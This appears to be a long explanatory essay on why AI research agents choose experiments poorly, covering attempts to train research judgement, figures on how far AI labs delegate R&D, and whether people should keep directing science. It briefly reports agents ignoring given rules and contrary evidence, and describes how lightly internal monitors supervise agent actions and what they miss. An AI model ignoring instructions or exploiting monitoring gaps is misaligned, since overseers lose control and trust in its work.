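One explanation for these failures is that the models are capable enough but the software around them is poor. This software controls what an agent remembers, when it gets a review and whether it may stop. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay summarising the shadow evaluations, objected that the evaluations test this software as much as the model. Two-thirds of the co-authors surveyed before the runs also thought that the software might explain a failure.

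Some of the failures do look like software problems. During a long run, the software condenses an agent's history to fit its limited working memory, and instructions can get lost. Both agents acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. Both also exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each restart lost part of the agent's history.

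But the run with more restarts wasn't noticeably worse, and changing the software didn't fix the main problems. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in Codex, OpenAI's own program. After the trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw set-up. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, again drawing too much from one result. The team spent less time refining the Codex version, so a much better program might still help.

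A second explanation is lack of persistence. The Opus 4.8 agents stopped with most of their credit unspent, even though they could see how much was left. Kirgis and colleagues think that models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly. An agent may not plan for the hundreds of times it could revise a paper in an afternoon.

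A lack of persistence can't fully explain the papers' flaws, because GPT-5.6 Sol used its entire budget and still produced a similar paper. The reviewers also objected far more to the choice of experiments and data than to the number of experiments. More of the same work would probably have led to longer papers with the same flaws. Trial runs with the model's reasoning turned off produced much worse literature reviews and writing, but the underlying failures were the same.

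Poor judgement seems to be the largest part of the problem. The agents had reasonable hypotheses, working code, unused money and reviews that described what was wrong, but they still accepted small tests as decisive and treated major objections as minor. The same model, Opus 4.8, had been nearly as efficient as the best experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, where a score after every experiment showed whether an idea had worked.

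The co-authors disagreed about what "judgement" covers. Some thought the agents lacked creativity and had no other ideas once their first ones failed. Some suspected epistemic lock-in, meaning that the agents were too attached to their early conclusions to use new evidence. Kirgis and colleagues also point to an Epoch AI test, consistent with either explanation, in which models played a complex board game 30 times, kept notes on what they had learned, and did not improve.

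An experiment could help separate the two explanations. After an agent's approach has failed, researchers could give the results to a new copy of the model that has not seen the earlier reasoning. If the copy proposes a good alternative, the original agent was probably locked into its approach, and regular fresh starts might solve much of the problem. If the copy also has nothing better to suggest, the model is short of ideas and restarting it won't help. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have tried this themselves by starting helpers with no information about the failed approaches. They used helpers constantly for other work, but rarely to start over.

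## Why procedures are followed more reliably than experiments are chosen

Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best experts when it received a score after every experiment, but without those scores it wrote two papers that reviewers rejected. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can be true. Several teams have tried to train better judgement into models, and their results help to test these explanations.

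### Slow feedback

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Writing code suits this method because tests can check the code within seconds. Following a specification also suits it if someone can write a check for the result.

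The worth of a research question may become clear only after years of follow-up work. A model can go through 1,000 rounds of feedback in about 17 hours if each round takes a minute, but it would need 3,000 years if each round took three years.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that fields differ in how quickly mistakes become apparent. A proof checker responds within seconds. Simulating whether a new material is stable takes hours and gives only a rough indication, while making the material can take months and produce a result that someone still has to interpret. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.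 Direct evidence is weaker. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, two models became less efficient, but neither drop was statistically significant.

The best objection is that old papers can supply the missing feedback, since researchers already know which ones other people built on. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained models to read both titles and abstracts, reason about them and pick the more cited paper, rewarding correct choices. This raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-30B, from 69.7% to 82.7%. It was about as accurate on papers from 2025, after the period its training covered.

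But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, so the training mostly brought a weaker model up to the level of a stronger one. Abstracts also describe finished work, often including results that a researcher choosing a question would not have. Citation counts reflect fashion as well as importance. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) adds that citations take years to accumulate, so by the time they are available a model may have seen the papers in training.

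### Missing failures

A researcher who reports that mirror images improved a classifier may also have tried rotating, recolouring and cropping the pictures. If those changes didn't help, the paper may never mention them. A model trained on the paper then learns which choice worked, but not what the alternatives were or why the researcher dropped them.

Unpublished failures can also make bad ideas look good. Suppose 20 laboratories test a useless additive, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive. On average, one laboratory finds an effect and publishes it, while the other 19 publish nothing. A model reading the literature sees one success and no failures.

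Some evidence from chemistry suggests that the shortage of published failures makes models worse at predicting results. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues trained models to predict the outcomes of chemical reactions. When the training data favoured successes as much as the published literature does, the correlation between predicted and real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. The missing failures may also explain why models so rarely propose that an expected effect is absent. More published text doesn't seem to fix the problem. Zhong and colleagues found that giving models richer background on a field did little to bring their proposals closer to researchers' approaches.

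A model trained on few accounts of researchers dropping an idea may also be slow to drop one. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of cases.

Adding failures to the training data does not always help. In another study that Bisht and colleagues describe, Toniato and colleagues trained a chemistry model on 22 successful reactions and 748 artificial failures. Its accuracy rose from 52.9% to 58.6%, compared with 54.9% after training on the successes alone. With 220 successes, training on the successes alone worked better. Laboratories can also produce the missing records of failures by logging every experiment they run.

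### The pull of the obvious next step

A model trained to predict text learns what usually comes next. After a paper on a faster algorithm, the usual next step is to test the algorithm on more data or check one of the paper's claims. Developers then often train the model on people's preferences between answers. This can make its answers more alike, because raters tend to prefer what is familiar.

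Bisht and colleagues tested how alike models' ideas are. Twelve models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI each read 102 papers from materials science and biology, and proposed a new hypothesis for each paper ten times. A program then measured how similar the hypotheses were and converted the result into an effective number of distinct hypotheses:

effective number = exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the hypotheses, divided by the number of hypotheses. Ten identical hypotheses would count as 1, and ten completely different ones as 10.

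| Source of the ten hypotheses | Materials papers | Biology papers |
|---|---|---|
| One model, same paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ten models, same paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Asking ten models instead of one added less than one distinct hypothesis. But nobody measured how varied ten scientists' hypotheses would be, and the instructions asked for a hypothesis that logically extended the paper, which encourages similar answers. The test also doesn't show whether training on people's preferences caused the similarity, because it didn't include versions of the same models from before that training.

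Models also differ too much for the literature to be the whole explanation. In Kanke's study, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed non-obvious experiments much more often than Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the gap appeared on all seven papers. The four models presumably learned from much the same literature, so later training or some other difference between them must matter a lot. The more original experiments were not necessarily more worthwhile, though, since the AI reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments.

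### Knowledge that nobody writes down

An experienced chemist can tell from a curve that something went wrong without being able to say exactly how. Bisht and colleagues give examples from the search for solid electrolytes, materials that carry ions through a battery. Researchers who make them know which published recipes leave impurities and which high readings come from the shape of the sample. An agent without this knowledge may choose an experiment that looks informative but is impossible to carry out or gives a misleading result.

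As evidence, Bisht and colleagues point to GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. Laboratories had independently made only 736 of them when the results came out. Two chemists who examined the predictions judged that most were not new, could not be made with current techniques, or had no practical use. But nobody had tried to make most of the structures, so the 736 successes are weak evidence of how many are possible. GNoME also isn't a language model, and people had set it to search for stable structures.

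A lack of practical laboratory knowledge can't explain why agents choose badly in machine learning, where nearly all the work happens on computers. The agent that measured a cheerful personality by counting cheerful words didn't need bench experience to see that the measure was circular. Models also outscored most expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions, so a good deal of practical knowledge is written down. Tacit knowledge is probably an additional obstacle in the physical sciences rather than the main cause of the gap.

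### Importance and values

A better battery material might conduct ions faster, last longer, cost less to manufacture or be easier to recycle. Two researchers who agree on every fact can still choose different experiments because one wants cheap storage for power grids and the other wants to power aircraft. Training therefore can't reward a single right choice of experiment, because the right choice depends on whose aims it should serve.

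Experts disagree a great deal about the quality of research ideas. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 editors and editorial board members of management journals to sort research ideas into four levels. Their agreement was 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. They had some shared sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between levels in different places. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, eight models chose a future direction for existing research, and they often showed a consistent preference for one that the original researchers had not recommended. That could reflect poor judgement or different priorities.

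Differences in values don't explain plain mistakes, such as treating six weak tests as proof that no method can work. A model can also learn one person's priorities. *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate scoring model on each researcher's ratings of candidate ideas, then uses it to train a small language model to propose ideas that the researcher would rate highly. This avoids needing a universal standard of importance. However, researchers rate the ideas before anyone has carried them out, and when Si, Yang and Hashimoto had researchers carry out ideas, advance ratings were mostly poor predictors of how the projects turned out.

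### Five attempts to improve judgement

If slow feedback or missing records are the main problem, faster feedback or more complete records should help. The attempts so far differ in what the model learns from and in what counts as success.

| Attempt | What the model learns from | Does training change its weights? | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal decisions | The standing of the journal that published each idea | Yes | Naming the right level |
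| Research preference models | Scores of earlier attempts, and short trial runs | No | A higher score on a task |
| Research histories | Successive versions of researchers' code | In one version | Resembling the researchers' next decision |
| Execution rewards | Results of running the model's own ideas | In one version | A higher score on a task |
| Experimental Experience Modeling | Lessons from earlier experiments in the same project | No | A grader's score for the project |

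### Learning from journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou collected articles from eight social sciences and had experts sort the journals into four levels of standing. A program reduced each article to its research question and theoretical framing, removing the methods, the results, and the author and journal names. The researchers trained small models on 2,094 to 5,593 of these summaries per field, each labeled with its journal's level. They tested the models on articles published after June 2025.

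The best model in each field named the correct level 55.0% to 85.5% of the time, with the lowest rate in public administration and the highest in psychology. In management, the researchers could compare models with people.

| Management ideas | Correct level (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of the 48 editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% |
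| Model trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 40.3% |
| Average of 11 leading models, March 2026 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 27.1% |

The majority votes leave out ideas with tied votes. Each editor rated only eight ideas, and unlike the trained models, the editors hadn't studied thousands of labelled examples.

The leading models were better at judging ideas than their scores in the table suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast picked the idea from the higher level in 74% to 79% of pairs. GPT-4.1 did so in 76.0% of pairs before training and 84.3% after. Much of what models learned from training was probably where each field draws the lines between its levels.

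The results may also depend partly on cues that have little to do with an idea's worth. Journals specialise, and the management articles came from only 19 of them, so a model could learn which topics tend to appear in which journals. When the researchers shortened the summaries to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller version's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so the smaller model seems to have relied heavily on wording.

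*Merit or networks?* (2026) uses a similarly trained model to study where papers get published. It acknowledges that using the model's score to explain journal placement is partly circular. The score predicts what journals will accept and doesn't measure intrinsic merit. The training data also contain only published ideas, not those that researchers or editors rejected altogether.

The result weakens the argument that judgement is too tacit for a machine to learn. Nobody wrote down the editors' rules, yet models learned to predict many of their decisions from examples. Training a model to reason its way to an answer worked less well, as one would expect if the standards are hard to put into words. However, the researchers tried only one such method.

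### Choosing among candidates before running them

A research preference model is a language model that chooses which experiment to run, with its weights left unchanged. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, added one to an agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. At each step, the agent writes 15 possible modifications of its best program so far. The preference model compares them in pairs, using the scores of earlier programs, until one is left, and the agent runs only that one. In a second version, the preference model can first run pilots of up to five minutes.

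The test had 20 tasks, each with a day of GPU time. A score of 0 matches the worst agent and 1 matches the best published result.

| How the agent chose | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning only | 0.711 |
| By reasoning and pilots | 0.729 |
| By running all 15, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |

Pilots achieved about 70% of the improvement possible from picking the best candidate each time ((0.729 − 0.684) / (0.748 − 0.684)). Both versions took about 15 hours to match the final score that the unguided agent reached in 24. The advantage on any single task is small, since a guided run beats an unguided one only about 59% of the time.

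Pilots seem to compensate well for weak foresight. In a separate test on pairs of candidates, three leading models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time by reasoning alone. A five-minute pilot raised accuracy to 78.5%, and a four-hour pilot to 84.0%. But even near-perfect choices raised the agent's score by only 0.064, so the quality of the candidates must also have limited the score. Every task also had a fixed measure of success.

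### Learning from the choices that papers omit

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, recovered some of the missing choices from the public change histories of code that researchers publish with their papers. A language model grouped the changes into research decisions, such as adding a comparison or replacing part of a method, and a program checked that the cited changes existed. This produced 13,271 decisions from 599 projects. The projects' researchers later replaced 12.1% of these decisions and abandoned 11.5%.

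The team then tested whether the histories help a model predict a project's next decision. Claude Opus 5 wrote general advice based on 19 projects, and a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used it to predict the early decisions in 134 others. A judge gave each prediction up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project as the actual decision and up to 2 for taking the same kind of action.

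| Advice given to the model | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| From the finished papers | 1.33 |
| From the histories, with the decisions shuffled | 1.35 |
| From the histories, in order | 1.62 |

Advice from finished papers did not help here, and advice from the same projects' histories helped only when the decisions were in the right order. This is the most direct evidence that published papers leave out something a model needs. The researchers also trained a small model on the decisions themselves. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for resembling what the projects' researchers had done then raised its score from 1.20 to 1.51.

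An AI system that makes the same next decision as a project's researchers may still be choosing badly, because that decision may have been a mistake. All the projects led to NeurIPS papers, so the data contain abandoned steps but few abandoned projects. The data also omit ideas that researchers rejected before writing any code.

### Rewarding ideas for their results

Running a model's ideas and scoring the results avoids relying on human choices. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this on two problems: training a small language model faster, and improving a method for teaching models mathematics. An automated system wrote the code for each idea, ran it on GPUs and returned the score.

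The researchers first ran a search without changing the models' weights. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed 50 or 80 ideas, some combining earlier successes and others meant to be completely new. The search raised accuracy on the mathematics problem from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. It cut the training time of the small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution takes 2.1 minutes.

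The researchers then used the scores to train the model Qwen3-30B by reinforcement learning. Its average idea improved on both problems, but its best idea did not. On the language-model problem, the number of ideas that were versions of the same two simple changes rose from 51 of the first 128 to 119 of 128 by the end of training.

An idea whose code failed to run scored zero, and more complicated ideas failed more often. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a conventional idea reaches 50% accuracy and its code runs 95% of the time, while an ambitious one reaches 65% and its code runs 40% of the time. The conventional idea scores 47.5 on average and the ambitious one 26, so training favours the conventional one. But a laboratory needs only one good result, and if it tries ten ambitious ideas that fail independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one will run.

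Immediate feedback therefore made the model's ideas more obvious. The researchers tried penalising similar ideas but stopped early when they saw no clear gain.

### Keeping lessons from earlier experiments

Experimental Experience Modeling (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a library of lessons from its past experiments. Each entry pairs the record of an experiment with a short lesson on when the finding applies, what the evidence supports and whether the direction deserves more resources. Before a large experiment, the agent looks for relevant lessons. If they don't settle whether to go ahead, it runs a pilot of at most two minutes to get the missing information. It then pursues, revises or drops the idea and adds the new lesson to the library.

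The agent scored 0.674 on 25 machine-learning topics, compared with 0.596 for the best rival system, and used 11.4% fewer tokens. The score for whether its conclusions followed from its results rose the most, from 0.442 to 0.582. Drawing conclusions that didn't follow from the results was the main weakness of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

The score fell to 0.506 without the library and to 0.565 without the pilots. Both are below the rival's score, so removing either part probably disrupted a system designed around it, and these drops overstate what each part adds. A language model did the grading. The library starts empty for every project, so the study doesn't show whether lessons carry over between projects.

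### What more data and feedback could fix

Attempts to supply missing records support the idea that their absence is one cause of the gap, and suggest that this cause can be fixed. Models predicted researchers' decisions better from code histories than from finished papers, and an agent that could access its own earlier lessons drew better conclusions. Larger collections of failed experiments could plausibly help further, especially in laboratory sciences, where few researchers publish them.

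Slow feedback seems to be a smaller barrier than expected, because citations and journal decisions are delayed signals that already exist in large numbers, and models can learn to predict them. Nobody has shown that a model trained this way chooses more valuable questions, and it may just choose what its field already likes.

None of the attempts removed the preference for obvious experiments, and reinforcement learning on results strengthened it. Other methods may do better, such as screening out unoriginal proposals, which worked for Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents.

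All of the attempts used text or code, so they didn't test physical know-how. They also didn't separate facts from values, because a model trained on journal decisions or NeurIPS projects learns the priorities of those communities, whether or not its user shares them.

Bisht and colleagues argue that larger models and better software will not be enough to close the gap, but the remedies they suggest mostly involve data and feedback. They propose training on scientific simulators, preserving the variety of models' ideas, and having AI systems publicly register every hypothesis before testing it, so that failures stay on record. Most of the limit therefore looks temporary, although feedback on physical experiments will remain slow. More data will not remove the dependence on values, because it can show what people want but can't decide whose aims a laboratory should serve.

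A more direct test would be to give a model trained by one of these methods an open question, with no score and no list of candidates, and compare its work with the same model's work before that training. Shadow evaluations already provide a way to do this.

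## What scientists still decide, and how well they decide it

OpenAI says its own staff still set its research priorities. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published figures on how much of the rest of the work they now give to AI systems.

### Inside the AI companies

By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company made it:

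1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models.
2. It sorted these into 542 kinds of task at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model rated the tasks on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone).

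"Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The person who writes the instruction chooses the task, so Claude can lead work without any say in whether it is worth doing. None of the work reached AL5. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and on roughly two-thirds of all the work it collaborated without leading.

The share of tasks that Claude leads also does not always show who makes the important decisions. Suppose a project has 20 tasks, and a researcher chooses the question while Claude leads the other 19. Claude has led 95% of the tasks, but the researcher's choice determined what all of them were for.

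Supervision of AI agents can be light. In August, one system at Anthropic checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Both systems look for dangerous actions, so neither would catch a harmless but pointless experiment.

Outsiders can't easily check the 26% figure because Anthropic's own models did the rating. Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures. In the first results from this kind of access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds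 that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers remain very uncertain about what the evidence means. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that knowledge of this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

OpenAI found that by mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI also sorted what the agents wrote by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Agents were writing more in every phase than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

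That share is weak evidence about who plans, because planning takes few words. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines, so even an agent that made half of the planning decisions would spend most of its output on other things. The intervention figures are more useful. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers at OpenAI therefore choose the task and then often step in while the agent works on it.

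At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier report on speed, but it fits better with the finding that people still steer most code changes. He uses the term to include AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, all of which a person can steer.

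| Company | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of the work | Kinds of task, rated by Claude | Who chose the tasks |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday | Running time | How useful the work was |
| Google DeepMind | People steered or contributed to 88% of changes | Code changes | Decisions that involve no code |

The three figures can't be compared with one another, and none of them measures how good anybody's choices are.

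In an internal test, Anthropic checked whether Claude could pick a better next step than the researcher had at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic published the result in *When AI builds itself*, which argues that the company is delegating more and more of AI development. Researchers are most likely to have chosen badly at difficult points, so Claude might not do as well on a typical decision. Choosing the next step in a session that a researcher has already started is also much easier than deciding what the session should be about.

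People outside the AI companies divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If the same holds in research, well-informed researchers get more out of an agent than poorly informed ones, and choosing experiments well matters more as carrying them out gets easier.

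A researcher named Yang told Der Spiegel (2026) that humans still decide which part of the code current AI models should improve. Yang said a truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself.

### Three results from the natural sciences

Because laboratory experiments are expensive, people usually decide which ones to run. Three results from 2026 show how much of the remaining work AI now does.

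| | Google's Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Anthropic's 950 agents, molecular biology | OpenAI's GPT-6.2, protein design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Researchers | Apparently the company's staff | Apparently the company's staff |
| Candidates | AI agents | AI agents | GPT-6.2, helped by specialised biology models |
| Choice of what to test | Researchers | Agents narrowed the field, then human scientists ran tests | Partly the specialised models |
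| Interpretation | Researchers | Company and outside biologists disagree | Mostly a reading of whether the protein bound |

Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini models. Some propose hypotheses, others criticise and compare them, and a supervising agent coordinates the work. In a study published in *Nature* in May, researchers asked it for existing drugs and other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. They chose some of its suggestions and tested them on four lines of leukaemia cells, with a line of non-cancerous cells for comparison. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) reports that one compound, KIRA6, was most active against one of the four lines and weaker against two others.

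Testing only the selected candidates can't show whether the researchers chose well, since the rejected ones might have been just as effective. Kanke avoided this problem by running nearly all of the proposed experiments, which is much less practical with cancer cells.

An earlier study with Co-Scientist tested 25 drugs on small laboratory-grown models of liver tissue. Two of three AI-recommended drugs of one type significantly reduced scarring. This is encouraging, but three drugs are too few for a comparison with the success rate of drugs that scientists choose.

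A different system, Robin, took over one more of the researchers' choices. Scientists had it work on dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Robin proposed a treatment strategy, and after the first laboratory results it recommended next measuring which genes were active in cells treated with a particular compound. The scientists ran that experiment and found increased activity in a gene involved in moving fats out of cells. Robin later suggested two more drugs, one of which had the same effect on that gene. People still chose the disease and did the laboratory work. Thakur notes that the gene result was another clue to investigate and didn't prove how the treatment worked.

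The Anthropic result shows how much can depend on interpretation. Anthropic announced in September that 950 Claude agents had read the literature, formed hypotheses and, after 21 hours, found a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. Human scientists do the laboratory's experiments. Anthropic said the pattern had not been described before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The comparison angered some biologists. One wrote that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) also reports criticism that earlier research existed and that the company had exaggerated.

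Both sides could be right about the DNA and still disagree about how important the pattern is, which depends on what the enzyme does and whether anyone can use it. Searching millions of sequences for unusual ones saves biologists time. But an unusual sequence becomes important only through later experiments, and someone has to judge whether they are worth running.

In the protein case, people had much less to interpret. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported tests on five targets, with evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to them. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate is fine for a cheap test that a laboratory can run in batches. If each design succeeds independently 11% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 −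 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. The laboratory doesn't need to predict accurately which designs will work, because it can test them, but someone did have to decide that binding to these five targets was worth achieving.

Some researchers expect this division of labour to last. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that AI can search nearby possibilities on an industrial scale, while framing questions and recognising which results matter "remains deeply human". Fang, Zitnik and colleagues imagine biomedical research in which scientists choose the experiments and AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Both describe a good arrangement, but we need evidence of how well scientists choose experiments to know whether they should keep the choice because they are good at it.

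### How well scientists choose

Scientists as a group choose experiments cautiously. *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (Rzhetsky et al., 2015) models biomedical chemistry as a network of molecules, linked by the published relationships between them. A molecule with many links counts as important, and a link between two molecules far apart in the network counts as a difficult discovery. The paper uses millions of papers and patents from a 30-year period to estimate which links scientists tend to look for. Scientists mostly added to what was known about molecules that were already important, and they became more conservative over time.

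The researchers then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network. The scientists' actual strategy worked well when a field was new but was inefficient later on. Taking more risks and publishing failures would have sped up discovery substantially. Safe experiments can still be a sensible choice for individual scientists, whose careers need steady output, even when those choices slow discovery overall.

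The simulation rewards finding links, so it doesn't distinguish discoveries that matter from ones that don't. A scientist who sticks to a well-known molecule may have good medical reasons. Even so, the study casts doubt on whether the literature offers examples of good choices, and language models learn from the same literature. Agents' ideas already stay closer to their sources than later human papers do.

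Forecasting studies test individual judgement more directly. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, had 30 scientists design programmes to get people to exercise more, then tested 54 of the programmes at once on about 61,000 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits. Before seeing the results, professors of public health, practitioners of behavioural science and members of the public predicted how well the programmes would work, but none of these groups could pick out the ones that worked best.

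Experts did better in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), in which DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how different incentives would affect people's effort on a dull typing task. The average of their forecasts was quite accurate and beat 96% of the individual forecasters. Senior and highly cited academics were no more accurate than the others. Non-experts were worse at predicting the size of the effects, but just as good at ranking the incentives.

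The contrast between the two studies probably has to do with how the forecasters' mistakes were related. An average cancels errors that differ from person to person but keeps errors that everyone shares. If s is the typical size of the shared error and p the typical size of the personal one, the average of n forecasters has a typical error of

√(s² + p²/n).

Here are two invented groups whose members are almost equally accurate on their own.

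| Forecasters averaged | Mostly personal errors (s = 2, p = 10) | Mostly shared errors (s = 8, p = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 8.0 |

A committee is good at correcting the errors in the middle column but does almost nothing about those in the last column, which its members share. For example, asking more people from a field won't remove that field's preference for safe experiments. Asking many copies of one AI model has the same limitation, and different models also have quite similar ideas.

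Peer review has both problems. Two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of them. If each had picked 24 papers out of 100 at random, they would have disagreed on about 36 or 37, so they did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first NeurIPS experiment, compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' later citations in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The scores had no correlation with citations among the accepted papers, but they did among the rejected papers, many of which were published elsewhere. The reviewers could identify weak papers, but they couldn't tell which good papers would become influential. If the same is true of proposals, scientists are better at rejecting bad experiments than at picking the best ones, and a laboratory that can fund only ten experiments out of a hundred has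 more need of someone who can pick the best.

Experts choose experiments well in some settings. Only the newest models beat the experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks. But those experts saw a score after every experiment, and researchers get no such score when choosing a question.

### What depending on human judgement means

People often say that choosing experiments "depends on human judgement". They may mean that humans choose more accurately than machines, or that humans are entitled to choose, however accurate they are. Evidence about forecasting is relevant to the first claim but has very little bearing on the second.

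On accuracy, unreliable experts make it difficult to tell how good a model is. In *Ideation Arena*, two experts who compared the same pair of research ideas agreed 56.8% of the time. Assume that one idea in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement of 56.8% gives q ≈ 0.68, so a judge that always picked the better idea would match any given expert only 68% of the time. A model that scores 65% on this measure could be nearly perfect, or no better than an expert who had learned the same habits.

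The calculation assumes there is a right answer. If experts disagree because they want different things, no judge can be perfect, because a model that agrees with one expert must disagree with another. If experts share a bias, a model can match them closely by copying that bias. Experts agreed more often on the safety proposals in *TASTE*, but only on pairs the researchers had chosen for being clear.

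A better test of accuracy would compare the outcomes of experiments rather than experts' opinions of proposals. A laboratory could let its scientists choose half of its experiments and an agent the other half, run them all under the same budget, and have people who don't know who chose each experiment judge the results after a year or two. The judges would still need to agree on what counts as a valuable result, so the test would show how well each side serves a given goal but not which goal is right.

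Having the authority to set research priorities is separate from being good at it. OpenAI's statement that people "set our research priorities" can be true even if those people set them badly. A company could keep people in charge of its priorities even after its agents became better at choosing them, but it would then need a reason to do so.

### Whether people should direct research even if AI chooses better

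In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI beats human researchers at the main tasks of science, making fewer mistakes, showing less bias and working faster. They still conclude that people should direct research, because one essential aim of science is for humanity to understand the world and pursue that understanding for human ends.

One proposal sets two conditions for handing a task to AI. First, the scientific community must be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so. Second, humans who can be held accountable must judge which questions matter and what the answers mean for people.

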